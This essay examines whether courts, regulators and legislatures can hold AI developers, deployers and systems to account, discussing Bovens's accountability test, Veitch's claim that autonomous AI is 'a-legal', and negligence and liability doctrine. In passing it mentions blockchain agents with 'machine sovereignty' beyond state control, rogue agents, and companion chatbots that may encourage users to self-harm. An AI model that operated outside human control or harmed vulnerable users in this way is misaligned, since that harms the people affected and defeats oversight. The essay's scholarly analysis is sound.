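# Can existing legal and political institutions hold the power of new AI technologies to account?

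## What does it mean to hold power to account?

Accountability means that people who hold power answer for how they use it, as when a minister has to explain a failed policy to parliament or a surgeon appears before a disciplinary tribunal. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required every property holder in England to give a count of their possessions, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. In modern use the direction has reversed, and rulers account to the people they govern.

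People now make the same demand of artificial intelligence (AI), and of the companies and governments that build and use it. They disagree about whether courts, regulators, legislatures and elections can hold them to account, and judging this requires a fairly exact idea of what these institutions do when they work.

### Bovens's test

Much of the literature on AI uses a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who was writing about the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

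Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set doses of a blood thinner, based on each patient's weight, blood tests and other prescriptions. One night the system sets a dose ten times too high, nobody notices, and the patient dies. The hospital is the actor, and a health inspectorate can serve as the forum. For the hospital to be accountable, it must be obliged to explain and justify what it did, including why it bought the system, how it tested it and who was supposed to check the doses. A press release expressing regret is not enough. The inspectors must be able to ask further questions, such as who switched off the high-dose alarm, and to reach a verdict. The hospital must also face possible consequences, such as a fine or an order to stop using the system.

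Scholars have argued over the last element, consequences. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, may still secure redress, and because bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty.

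A relationship either passes this test or fails it. Bovens offers three separate criteria for judging how well it works: whether it gives citizens control over those who govern, restrains abuse of power, and makes institutions learn. A relationship can meet one criterion without meeting the others. For example, an inspectorate that fined the hospital heavily but never found out why the dose was wrong might deter carelessness without teaching anyone anything.

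Identifying the actor is often the hardest part of holding power to account. In large organisations, so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make its head answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens finds the last approach the most morally adequate. Treating the organisation as a single actor is easier, because the forum need not work out which official did what.

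### The hands behind an AI system

When a hospital uses AI, many of the people who contribute to its decisions work outside the hospital. An AI model is a mathematical function that engineers produce by training it on data instead of writing out each rule. An AI system is software that uses one or more models to turn inputs into predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on other computer systems with little human direction. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that plans a holiday, compares hotels and then books the rooms and flights itself.

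The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the person or body that uses it, which in the dosing case is the hospital. Other firms may also work on the system before it reaches the deployer. The Law Commission describes a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor obtains a general-purpose model from a developer and trains it further for the medical task, a specialist firm prepares the data, and another writes the surrounding software. All of these firms shape the system, though some will never deal with patients.

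AI models are also opaque. Even the designers of a modern model often cannot tell why it produced a particular output, which is a problem for any test that begins with a duty to explain. The Law Commission notes the objection that nobody can read a person's reasons from their firing synapses either, so critics of AI may be applying a double standard. But a forum can ask a pharmacist which factors she considered and check her answer against other evidence. An AI model can also give an explanation when asked, but it may not match the process that produced the dose.

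### Responsibility, liability and transparency

People often use "accountability" for several related ideas. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021) first distinguishes several senses of the word. Forensic accountability means determining who should answer for a bad event after it has happened. Agent accountability arises when one party delegates a task to another and checks the performance. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts on another's behalf, not a software agent.) Accountability as a virtue is a standing readiness to accept scrutiny and put things right.

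Confusing these senses leads to fruitless arguments. Lechterman cites research on the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics can therefore both be correct. An AI company could similarly answer to its investors every quarter without ever answering to the dead patient's family.

A person is responsible for an event when they are linked to it in a way that makes praise or blame fitting. On one influential philosophical view, nobody can be accountable for something unless they are responsible for it. Writers on computing have tended to see a weaker connection between the two. Lechterman reports Helen Nissenbaum's position that one can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact has done without being responsible for it. If accountability required a blameworthy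 human, a patient's family might have no one to question about a dose that nobody chose, whereas on Nissenbaum's view the hospital can still owe them an answer.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of research, treats liability as a sub-concept of accountability. This is partly reasonable, since liability is one of the consequences an actor may face. But liability doesn't guarantee an explanation, because an insurer can pay the family under a confidential settlement that gives none. An ombudsman can also get a full explanation from a hospital that pays nothing.

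Transparency means that outsiders can see what is going on. It gives a forum information to examine, but on Bovens's definition it falls short of accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Outsiders may still not understand what they see. Lechterman recounts that when Reddit released code showing how it moderated content, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Full disclosure can also expose patients' data or trade secrets.

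Lechterman warns that accountability mainly checks conduct against existing standards and cannot supply those standards. Officials who faithfully follow the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, perfectly accountable. In the dosing case, inspectors with no agreed standard for how accurate such a system should be would have little to judge the hospital against, although the hospital's account might help them form one.

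### Applying the test to AI

Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that an actor is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information, discuss it with the actor, and impose a sanction. Kun finds all three powers in clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced their king to accept in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the armed force of the rest. Kun adds a final stage, in which the forum's judgement leads to changes in the AI system, because the purpose is to protect people from future bad decisions.

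Kun concludes that too much of today's AI fails the test. Kun supports this judgement with examples but doesn't count how many systems pass or fail. The example of failure comes from Houston, where a school district used a company's secret algorithm to score teachers by their pupils' test results. The district used the scores in decisions about dismissals and merit pay, yet neither it nor the teachers could find out how the software produced them. The teachers went to court, and the district stopped using the algorithm about a decade after introducing it.

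Kun's example of success is pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. In 2020 outside researchers examined whether the company properly tested its models for discrimination, under an American guideline that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics passed. But the audit is rather weak as a model case, because the company cooperated in it, there was no debate between actor and forum, and the only available sanction was publication of the results.

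### What each institution can demand and impose

**Civil courts** hear claims by one party that another has wronged it. The claimant usually has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. A judge can order the parties to hand over documents, lawyers can question witnesses, and the court can award damages or issue an injunction, which orders a party to do something or to stop doing it. None of this happens unless somebody with the money and the evidence to sue brings a claim.

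Only a legal person, meaning a human or a body that can hold legal rights and duties, can sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, and the Law Commission points out that temples in India and a river in New Zealand are too, in some form, so the category can change.

The claimant also needs a ground for liability:

- **Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury, as VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts* explains. The yardstick is what a "reasonable, prudent person" would have done, in the words of the reference site Infoplease.
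- **Strict liability** applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Legislatures and courts reserve it for particular activities and products.
- **Product liability** makes a maker or seller answer for harm from a defective product. The Law Commission explains that European countries adopted their present kind of regime from the 1980s, partly because producers had become so remote from the people who used their goods.
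- **Vicarious liability** makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong that another commits on its behalf. If a hospital pharmacist is careless at work, the patient can sue the hospital.

Lawyers are still debating how far these doctrines apply to AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how English private law applies to new technology, published a statement on the question in July 2026.

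**Criminal courts** can impose the heaviest consequences, including prison. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and for most offences it must also prove the defendant's state of mind. Some offences require that the defendant acted in order to bring about the forbidden result. For others it is enough that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, which means unreasonably taking a risk they were aware of. A company has no mind, so prosecutors generally have to find a person whose actions and state of mind the law attributes to it. Criminal courts are less able to obtain an explanation, because in many countries the accused may decline to give one. Governments may escape criminal penalties altogether. When Bovens wrote in 2007, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from them.

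In **judicial review**, courts examine whether a public body acted lawfully. Judges ask whether the body had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure, and weighed only the relevant considerations and all of them. In the Law Commission's example, an official deciding on a spousal visa should consider the state of the marriage and ignore the applicant's hair colour. The court can strike the decision down. It then usually sends the matter back to the same body, which may lawfully reach the same result if it corrects the error.

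**Regulators** can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue. Depending on their statutes, they can inspect premises, demand records, issue fines and withdraw licences. In 2023 the British data protection regulator fined the video platform TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Other supervisory bodies, such as ombudsmen and audit offices, have few enforcement powers, and Bovens observes that they draw their influence from the minister or parliament to whom they report. A regulator that approves a medical device before it goes on sale is exercising control, which is broader than accountability. Accountability comes afterwards, when the maker has to explain what went wrong.

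**Legislatures** hold governments to account along a chain of delegation. Voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each must explain their actions to those who gave them power. A parliament can summon ministers and open inquiries, and in parliamentary systems it can remove the government. It has less power over a private company. A committee may question executives in public, but it cannot dismiss them. Parliament's strongest tool is a new law, which mostly governs future conduct.

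Elections let voters punish a government by removing it from office, but give them almost no power to question it. Voters depend on parliaments, journalists and auditors to find out what the government has done, and must use a single vote to judge everything from taxes to hospital software.

### Company, government or machine

The company, the government and the AI system itself might each have to answer for harm, and they stand in very different positions.

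A company faces courts, regulators, investors and customers, but not voters. Market pressure can make firms submit to outside scrutiny. Makers of networking equipment, for example, have it tested for compatibility because customers won't buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices. Legal requirements can also compel scrutiny, as they do for the roadworthiness of cars. Kun argues that neither market pressure nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

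A government that uses AI is answerable to almost all the forums described above, including elections. But people outside the government may hold the knowledge it needs to answer them, as in Houston, where officials had to justify scores they could not explain. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that accountability suffers if the public can demand answers only from officials when other parties have equally important responsibilities. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a software supplier whose chief executive builds in sounder principles than the administration had asked for. Citizens might well get better decisions, but they did not choose her and cannot remove her.

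The AI system itself is the strangest candidate for being held to account. In Lechterman's summary, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argue that an AI system cannot be responsible for wrongdoing because it lacks the relevant intentions, but can be accountable because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) goes further and examines what a software agent would need to take part in accountability relationships itself, emphasising learning and better future conduct. Engineers could retrain or withdraw the dosing system after the patient's death. It is much less clear whether the prospect of this could make the system more careful beforehand, as the prospect of a fine might make the hospital. According to the Law Commission, nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system in England and Wales, so a court has to get answers about the overdose from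 a human or an organisation.

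## What is the argument that AI escapes legal and political control?

The legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that courts and governments are losing the ability to get such answers. He thinks the most autonomous AI systems are starting to move outside the distinction between legal and illegal, so more law of the familiar kind would not restrain them. This claim is more radical than the common complaint that the law on AI is too slow or too weak.

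He doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI power grows by lawful means. Companies develop the technology within the law or in its loopholes, and governments buy it.
2. Autonomous systems then act in ways that no legal category fits. They are not legal persons, and their programmers no longer determine what they do, so a court can call their acts neither legal nor illegal.
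3. Sanctions cannot move these systems. Nobody can jail an AI agent, and it lacks the fears and loyalties through which punishment and reward work on people.
4. Law routinely authorises unaccountable power. Until the 1990s, for example, English law let a husband rape his wife with impunity.
5. Democracies leave economic power largely outside popular control, because their constitutions protect private property from the voters.
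6. Authoritarian states fail too. They can coerce citizens and companies, but they cannot threaten software, which also crosses borders easily.

Veitch concludes that existing institutions cannot restrain the harm that AI may do. His points about law and democracy would apply equally to banks or oil companies, and he takes several of them from writers who died long before modern AI. He argues that AI is a special case because the systems themselves fit no legal category and do not respond to punishment. If he is wrong about that, he still has a serious but old criticism of capitalist legal systems.

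He is inconsistent about how far AI has already escaped the law. In some passages he says it only "starts to" exceed the law's reach, and does so "selectively", while in others he treats applying legal norms to an autonomous system as already a category mistake.

### Venture legalism

Veitch calls the lawful growth of AI power "venture legalism", a play on venture capitalism, in which investors accept a high risk of failure in return for a few very large gains. Venture legalists use lawful means to build risky, profitable technology ahead of regulation. The term first appeared in *The Perfect Storm* (Veitch, 2024), an article on AI and financial technology. In it, Veitch described a merger of capitalism with new forms of digital power. He argued that the merger was producing new kinds of organised irresponsibility, in which institutions disperse responsibility for large harms so that nobody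 answers for them.

According to Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission whom Veitch cites, companies can escape legal and political control for three reasons. AI systems can help their users get around existing law, for instance by modelling ways to avoid tax. Large companies can move across borders, while enforcement is split among many small agencies with little money. Finally, governments are often the companies' customers, especially for surveillance and security, and have their own reasons to keep the technology from public view.

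All of this concerns the conduct of companies and officials, which existing law can classify. For example, if a court finds out that a lender's software treats a racial group unfairly, it can recognize this as discrimination. Nemitz's reasons explain why courts may never find out about such conduct, or may lack the power to act on it.

Veitch accepts that companies have moved ahead of the law before. Scholars of technology finance describe a strategy of "invest first, get approval later". A ride-hailing company, for example, might start operating in a city without taxi licences and, once it has a million customers, persuade the council to change the rules. Conduct that was legally doubtful then becomes lawful. Veitch thinks AI reverses this order, and calls the new pattern "legal first, a-legal later", in which a company lawfully trains and sells a system that then develops capacities no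 legislature can bring back within the law.

Veitch's main example of the later stage is decentralised AI, which he takes from a 2025 paper by Botao Hu and colleagues. They describe AI agents that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly without a central operator. Such an agent can control its own money and computing resources, which Hu and colleagues call "machine sovereignty". Veitch infers that states will become less able to regulate these agents as the agents grow more independent.

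### From scraping to a-legality

Hans Lindahl, in *Asymmetrical Recognition*, uses "a-legal" for behaviour that challenges the distinction between legal and illegal itself. In Veitch's version, an a-legal act is one to which nobody can apply the law at all, unlike an illegal act, which a law covers and forbids. Veitch also cites Christodoulidis (2014), who in *Lindahl's Phenomenology of Legality* describes a-legality as an interruption that the legal order cannot "domesticate", meaning that it cannot make the interruption familiar by fitting it into one of its own categories.

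Veitch explains the idea by contrasting two stages in the life of an AI model. In the first, a company scrapes the internet, copying text, music and images in bulk to use as training data. The company says this is lawful, while a novelist whose books it copied says it took her property without paying. They disagree about whether the scraping is legal, but they agree that it is either legal or illegal, and a court can decide which.

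The second stage begins when the trained model reasons and makes decisions that nobody wrote into it. Suppose a hospital uses the model to manage its drug stocks, and it cancels an order for insulin. The novelist can still sue over the copying, but Veitch argues that no court can say whether the cancellation was legal or illegal. He compares applying modern law to such a system to reading a criminal statute to a horse. His first reason is that the model is not a legal person, so legal ideas such as intention and responsibility don't apply to it. His second is that rules and penalties don't motivate it.

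Yet when he discusses authoritarian states, Veitch writes that AI agents can "act seditiously, and break the law" but cannot be punished. If an agent can break the law, at least one legal category fits what it does. The two passages are compatible only if he means that a court could call the act unlawful but could do nothing to the machine. In that case, his second step adds little to his third, which is about sanctions.

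### The parallel with Foucault

Veitch also compares AI with what the French philosopher Michel Foucault called governmentality. Foucault argued that sovereigns traditionally ruled by making laws and punishing those who broke them, and that as modern states developed, a different kind of power grew up alongside this. It worked by arranging people's circumstances so that they would tend to behave in a certain way, "employing tactics rather than laws". For example, a city that wants fewer cars in its centre can forbid driving there, but it can also narrow the streets and remove parking spaces, which leaves drivers with no prohibition to break or to challenge in court.

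Governments came to depend on these techniques, and Veitch expects them to depend on AI in the same way. He points to the data-analysis company Palantir, whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Software that ranks benefit claimants or selects travellers for questioning can affect thousands of lives without any orders being given.

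This is a good reason to think that some AI power will escape legal notice, but it doesn't show that the power is a-legal. In the passage Veitch quotes, Foucault concluded that the state mattered less than people supposed. He didn't claim that law had stopped applying to it, and he noted that governments used laws as tactics. A shopkeeper can still ask a court whether the council had the authority to narrow her street. Human administrators were also behind the techniques Foucault described, whereas Veitch's argument requires a form of power that has become independent of humans.

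### Does a court have to classify the machine's act?

Courts regularly deal with harmful events that are neither legal nor illegal. When a branch falls on a pedestrian, the judge asks whether the landowner should have noticed that the tree was rotten, and doesn't need to decide whether the fall itself was legal. In the insulin case, a court could similarly ask whether the hospital was careless to let software cancel orders without a pharmacist's approval, or whether the developer tested the model properly. It wouldn't need to classify the cancellation as legal or illegal. Veitch's example of a horse doesn't support his argument, because courts can decide whether a keeper must pay when a horse tramples a neighbour, even though the law isn't addressed to horses.

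The obvious reply is that an AI system, unlike a branch, can reason, and that the more it decides for itself, the less fault there is to find in the conduct of the people around it. In a lecture published by the UK Supreme Court (2019), the speaker hints at a similar worry by saying that with computer algorithms "one still has human agency in the background". But the speaker was asking how legal doctrine should adapt to a more automated world, and so assumed that it can.

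Some questions do depend on the legal status of what a machine does. One is whether an employer is vicariously liable, as a hospital is when its pharmacist is careless. If software cancels a patient's insulin but cannot legally commit a wrong, the hospital may have nothing to be vicariously liable for. This could leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no human seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible. Contracts raise a similar problem. When an AI agent books a non-refundable flight, a court may have to decide whether the traveller is bound by a choice she never saw.

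These difficulties could leave a patient uncompensated in the insulin case. But they arise from particular rules, which a legislature can change. It could make hospitals strictly liable for harm done by their software, without having to decide whether the software had acted illegally.

An agent on a blockchain is a harder case, since the person who released it may be anonymous or dead. A court could still hold that releasing it was unlawful, but might have nobody to summon. Victims of hit-and-run drivers are in much the same position, because the law recognises the wrong done to them but they have no defendant. Veitch could fairly say that the harm still goes unrestrained, but that would be a failure of enforcement, which the police can sometimes fix by tracing a payment or seizing a server.

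### Unclassified or unclassifiable

New kinds of conduct often appear before anyone has made a rule for them. Lindahl's theory places such conduct beyond the limit of a legal order, as Minkkinen explains in *A-legal irruptions and spatial revolutions*, a review of Lindahl's 2013 book *Fault Lines of Globalization*. Inside the order, boundaries settle who ought to do what, where and when. Conduct beyond the limit is not ordered by the law at all, so the law neither permits nor prohibits it. Lindahl argues in *Boundaries, Limits, Fault Lines* that some of what a legal order has excluded remains within its reach, because the community could redraw its boundaries to include it. A boundary becomes a fault line only when it meets a claim that is "not merely unordered but also unorderable" for that community.

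Veitch's argument requires AI to be unorderable, but he shows at most that existing categories fit it badly, as they usually do with new technology. If no rule now covers software that cancels drug orders, a health ministry could write one tomorrow requiring a pharmacist to approve each cancellation. The rule might work poorly, or the hospital might ignore it, but each cancellation would then be either lawful or unlawful.

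The history of the internet is some evidence that the law can catch up with new technology. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2022), in *The alegality of blockchain technology*, recall that people also doubted whether legal rules could apply effectively to the early internet. It later became more centralised and came largely within the law's reach. Blockchains have resisted regulation for longer, which is why some people call them "alegal". The comparison gives Veitch some support, since it suggests that the law caught up partly because the technology changed. Centralisation gave regulators large companies to regulate. The most capable AI models also belong to a few companies and run in very large data centres, but an agent that ran without an operator would be more like a blockchain.

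### Claims that only people make

In Lindahl's own examples, the a-legal actors are people who reject the terms on which a legal order judges them. *A Crypto-Liberalism of Collective Self-Restraint?* (Ferrara, 2019) retells two of them. In one, a vagrant walks into an expensive restaurant and demands a dinner he clearly will not pay for. The waiter, apparently afraid of a scene, seats him, and when the food arrives the man smiles and invites the waiter to sit and share it. In the other, Indian farmers occupy and destroy fields of genetically modified crops belonging to Monsanto. Under property law, the farmers have damaged someone else's goods, but they are also contesting the legal order that makes such crops a company's property.

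Lindahl discusses a third case in more detail, the Supreme Court of Canada's 1998 ruling on whether Quebec had a right to secede unilaterally. The court had no trouble classifying unilateral secession as unconstitutional. But the separatists objected that the Canadian constitution had no authority over the matter, since they had never wanted to belong to the community it governs. No ruling under that constitution could meet their objection.

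Lindahl defines a-legal behaviour as behaviour that registers as legal or illegal but also raises a normative claim, a claim about how things ought to be, that neither label can accommodate. He says that behaviour which could not register at all would pose no challenge to the legal order and would "simply be irrelevant to the law". Veitch uses the term in almost the opposite way, calling AI a-legal on the ground that its operations cannot register. He quotes a passage in which Lindahl mentions the normative claim, but leaves the claim out when he applies the concept to AI.

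Software that cancels an insulin order is not arguing that hospitals should follow different rules. Veitch says that AI has a "normative impact" because it guides what people do, but a flood also changes what people do and makes no claim on them. A language model can produce a paragraph demanding rights for itself, but Veitch cannot rely on that because he holds that AI agents only imitate emotion and ethics.

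People could use AI to raise such a claim. For example, a group of programmers might release an agent on a blockchain because they believe states should have no control over money. They would resemble the Indian farmers quite closely, and Lindahl's concept would fit them well. But they would also be legal persons, so a court could question and punish them if the police could find them.

Lindahl's remedy fits AI even less well. He recommends "collective self-restraint", by which he means that a community should sometimes refrain from judging those who reject its order. He finds an example in the Quebec ruling, where the Canadian court declared unilateral secession unconstitutional but added that the law would not fix the outcome of any negotiations in advance and that judges would not supervise their political side. This restraint is sensible toward a people that may want to leave, but applied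 to dangerous software it would mean leaving the software alone, and Veitch's complaint is that nobody can restrain it.

The concept of a-legality is contested even in its original setting. In the article from which Veitch takes the remark about domestication, Christodoulidis asks whether a-legality can survive as a third value beside legal and illegal, or must eventually collapse into "illegal". Lindahl (2014), in *Reply to Critics*, maintains that it cannot be reduced to either. Loughlin (2014), in *A-legality or jus politicum?*, thinks the idea captures something special about politics and public law and does not extend to every kind of normative order. If Loughlin is right, it is doubtful that the concept applies to software.

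Ferrara objects that Lindahl confuses deliberately breaking a law in the name of a higher one with breaking the unspoken expectations that make rules intelligible. Rosa Parks did the first when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Alabama in 1955, and everyone involved understood what she was doing. Ferrara sees the vagrant's behaviour as an example of the second.

The vagrant gives Veitch his best chance of showing that AI escapes legal control. Law assumes that decision-makers can understand rules and dislike being punished, and an autonomous AI system may break that assumption without defying any particular law. Ferrara would drop this sense of a-legality from legal theory because it concerns something deeper than law, which law cannot fix. Veitch might agree, since he thinks the law cannot cope. But he would still have to show that courts cannot work around the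 broken assumption by judging the people who built or used the system, much as they judge the keeper of a horse.

### A milder diagnosis

Other legal scholars accept that AI disturbs the law in a general way without concluding that it escapes legal control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues offer a model that starts with the new things a technology lets people do and traces how these can upset existing regulation. They name three possible results: legal development, displacement and destruction. Broadly, the law may change to deal with the new conduct, technology may take over work that the law used to do, or the law may lose control. Veitch in effect predicts legal destruction for autonomous systems in general, but in the model it is one of three possibilities, and a technology might lead to different results in different areas of law.

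Liu and colleagues criticize governments for tackling each problem as it appears, which they compare to a game of whack-a-mole. Deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos made with AI, emerged in 2017. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in pornography made without the subject's consent, and California and China followed with their own bans a few months later. Critics found the laws narrow and full of loopholes. The focus on video also drew attention away from fake text, which might prove more useful for political deception. The same basic questions, such as who is liable and whether a machine counts as an actor or an object, were also coming up separately for autonomous weapons and driverless cars.

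In this episode, legislatures classified a new use of AI as illegal within about two years of its appearance, although Veitch could take the loopholes as support for his pessimism. Liu and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should deal together with the questions common to all these technologies, which would be pointless if no legal category could apply.

Veitch seems to have received no published reply. The closest is *Ordering of Human-Artificial Intelligent Constructs*, Arvidsson and Tranter's (2026) introduction to a journal symposium, which discusses claims that AI will end law but does not mention him. They suggest that predictions of radically different AI futures often rest less on hard evidence than on centuries-old stories about humans and the artificial life they create. They don't dismiss the end-of-law claims entirely, because they think digital technology is displacing the reading,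 writing and filing on which modern law depends.

Their point about evidence applies to Veitch's second step. Veitch gives no example of a court that tried to classify what an AI system had done and could not.

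## Can liability law deal with harm that no person intended or foresaw?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that it is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually do both, but the maker of a machine that learns cannot, because its later behaviour depends partly on what it learns in use. If such a machine injures somebody, it may not be fair to blame anyone.

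Today's AI agents fit this description better than the machines of 2004 did. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) points out that when an agent plans and acts over many steps, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. In the insulin case, the hospital might have asked its stock-management agent to reduce waste. Neither the hospital nor the developer was thinking of a cancelled insulin order.

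The law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them, although Matthias thought that legal liability would fail along with moral blame. The keeper of a tiger must pay if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage. An employer pays for an employee's carelessness even after proper training and supervision, and a bottler may have to pay for a bottle that explodes even if its inspections were the best in the trade. The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risk, or can most easily reduce it, should bear its cost.

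This reply shows that a legal system can compensate people for harm that nobody foresaw. It doesn't show that existing rules do so for AI, since an AI agent is not an animal or an employee, and may not be a product. Whether they do matters in the United States. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts say that American law may not cover rogue agents.

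### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what the person who caused the harm intended. If software has no intentions, a company might escape those rules by handing the work to software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that judges already have two ways to prevent this.

Courts can hold people liable without proof of what they actually intended in two ways. They can ascribe an intention, so that a man who throws a brick into a packed crowd counts as intending to injure someone, whatever he says he wanted. They can also apply an objective standard, as they do when they compare a driver with a reasonable driver and ignore what she was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. They would also require the people who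 design, maintain and use the programs to take reasonable care, even where a human actor would be liable only for recklessness or something worse. They think that, generally, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a program. A financial adviser who owes her clients the highest standard of care would still owe it if software chose the investments.

Ayres and Balkin think this is fair because courts consider what a person actually thought mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors of a man accused of making online threats had to show that he understood the fear he was causing, since a looser test might have frightened other people out of speaking. Software has no such liberty, and a lawsuit cannot frighten it. This argument is convincing about the software, but less so about the company behind it, which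 may withdraw a useful product if it fears being sued. Ayres and Balkin answer part of this objection by pointing out that courts don't excuse a person who knowingly defames a politician merely because an audience wanted to listen.

On this view, liability always falls on people or companies. Users are liable for what a program does on their behalf, as a principal is for an agent's actions. Those who design, train or supervise the program are liable if they do so carelessly, and those who host it for others must make it reasonably safe.

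Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat the software itself as an actor. They cite experiments in which AI agents stuck to goals and formed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, without making the agent a legal person. If a court can do this, Veitch is wrong that legal ideas such as intention cannot apply to something that isn't a legal person. But both articles are proposals and do not bind judges.

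### Negligence: duty and foreseeability

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) Most scholars who write about AI liability would prefer a stricter rule, but Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it is flexible enough to cover models with uses as different as writing software and advising patients.

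A claimant must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. This is fairly easy if she was physically injured, because American courts ordinarily impose a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. It is much harder if she suffered only financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and another whose chatbot holds sexualised conversations with a child and causes her severe distress. A human salesman would be liable for the fraud, but software cannot be liable for anything. Under existing doctrine, the developers have no duty to guard against these kinds of loss, so neither victim can recover from anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

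This gap is real, and it exists only because software has replaced a person. But judges could fill it without a new statute. Ramakrishnan suggests that they recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Courts have kept duties narrow for financial loss partly because a single mistake can cost thousands of strangers money. Limiting the new duty to conduct that resembles wrongs such as fraud and threats would partly address that concern.

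Matthias's argument is strongest on foreseeability. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, treats foreseeability as central to tort law and notes that AI companies often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, concedes that nobody foresees a model's outputs the way a car maker foresees what an airbag will do. He replies that the danger usually comes from an arrangement that people control and that is often easy to see.

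His example is the companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or lover. Companies marketed some of these chatbots to people with mental health problems and let children use them. Users could choose personas such as a "possessive girlfriend". Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people attribute personality to very simple conversational programs and come to trust them. The companies couldn't have predicted the words their chatbots would write to a particular teenager, but they could have predicted that some users would come to depend on the chatbots and that the chatbots might encourage them to hurt themselves.

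Much therefore depends on how precisely a court describes the harm. Anyone could foresee that software with the power to cancel drug orders will sometimes cancel one that a patient needs, even though nobody could have foreseen that the agent would cancel this insulin order on this day. Courts have generally accepted the broader description, and require only that the defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred. If an AI system did a kind of harm that nobody had considered, the first victim would probably still lose. Later victims would have stronger claims, because the first case would have put developers on notice.

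### Negligence: how much care is enough?

A developer breaches its duty if it omits a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. American lawyers often explain this with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average.

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that manages hospital drug stocks. The agent has a 1% chance of failing badly and causing $500 million in losses. For $2 million, the developer could add a check that cuts that chance to 0.2%.

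| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | $0 | $2 million |
| Chance of the failure | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm (chance × $500 million) | $5 million | $1 million |
| Total expected cost | $5 million | $3 million |

The check costs $2 million and reduces expected harm by $4 million, so omitting it is careless. A further check that cost $3 million and halved the remaining risk would reduce expected harm by only $500,000, so the developer could reasonably omit it.

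If the agent fails after the developer has added the first check, the patients and hospitals bear the whole $500 million loss, because the developer took reasonable care. Their expected loss is $1 million. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. It may be adequate for making developers careful, since in this example it gives the developer good reason to add the right check, but it is plainly inadequate for compensating victims.

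Strict liability would make the developer responsible for the remaining $1 million in expected damages. The developer still wouldn't buy the $3 million check, because skipping it would add only $500,000 in expected damages. But strict liability could affect whether the developer releases the agent. If the developer expected to earn $600,000 after paying for the first check, it would keep the agent off the market to avoid the $1 million in expected damages.

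Whether that result is good depends on how much other people would have benefited. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because general-purpose models bring large benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. If the agent would also have saved other people $3 million, strict liability would have blocked a product with $3.6 million in benefits and $1 million in expected harm.

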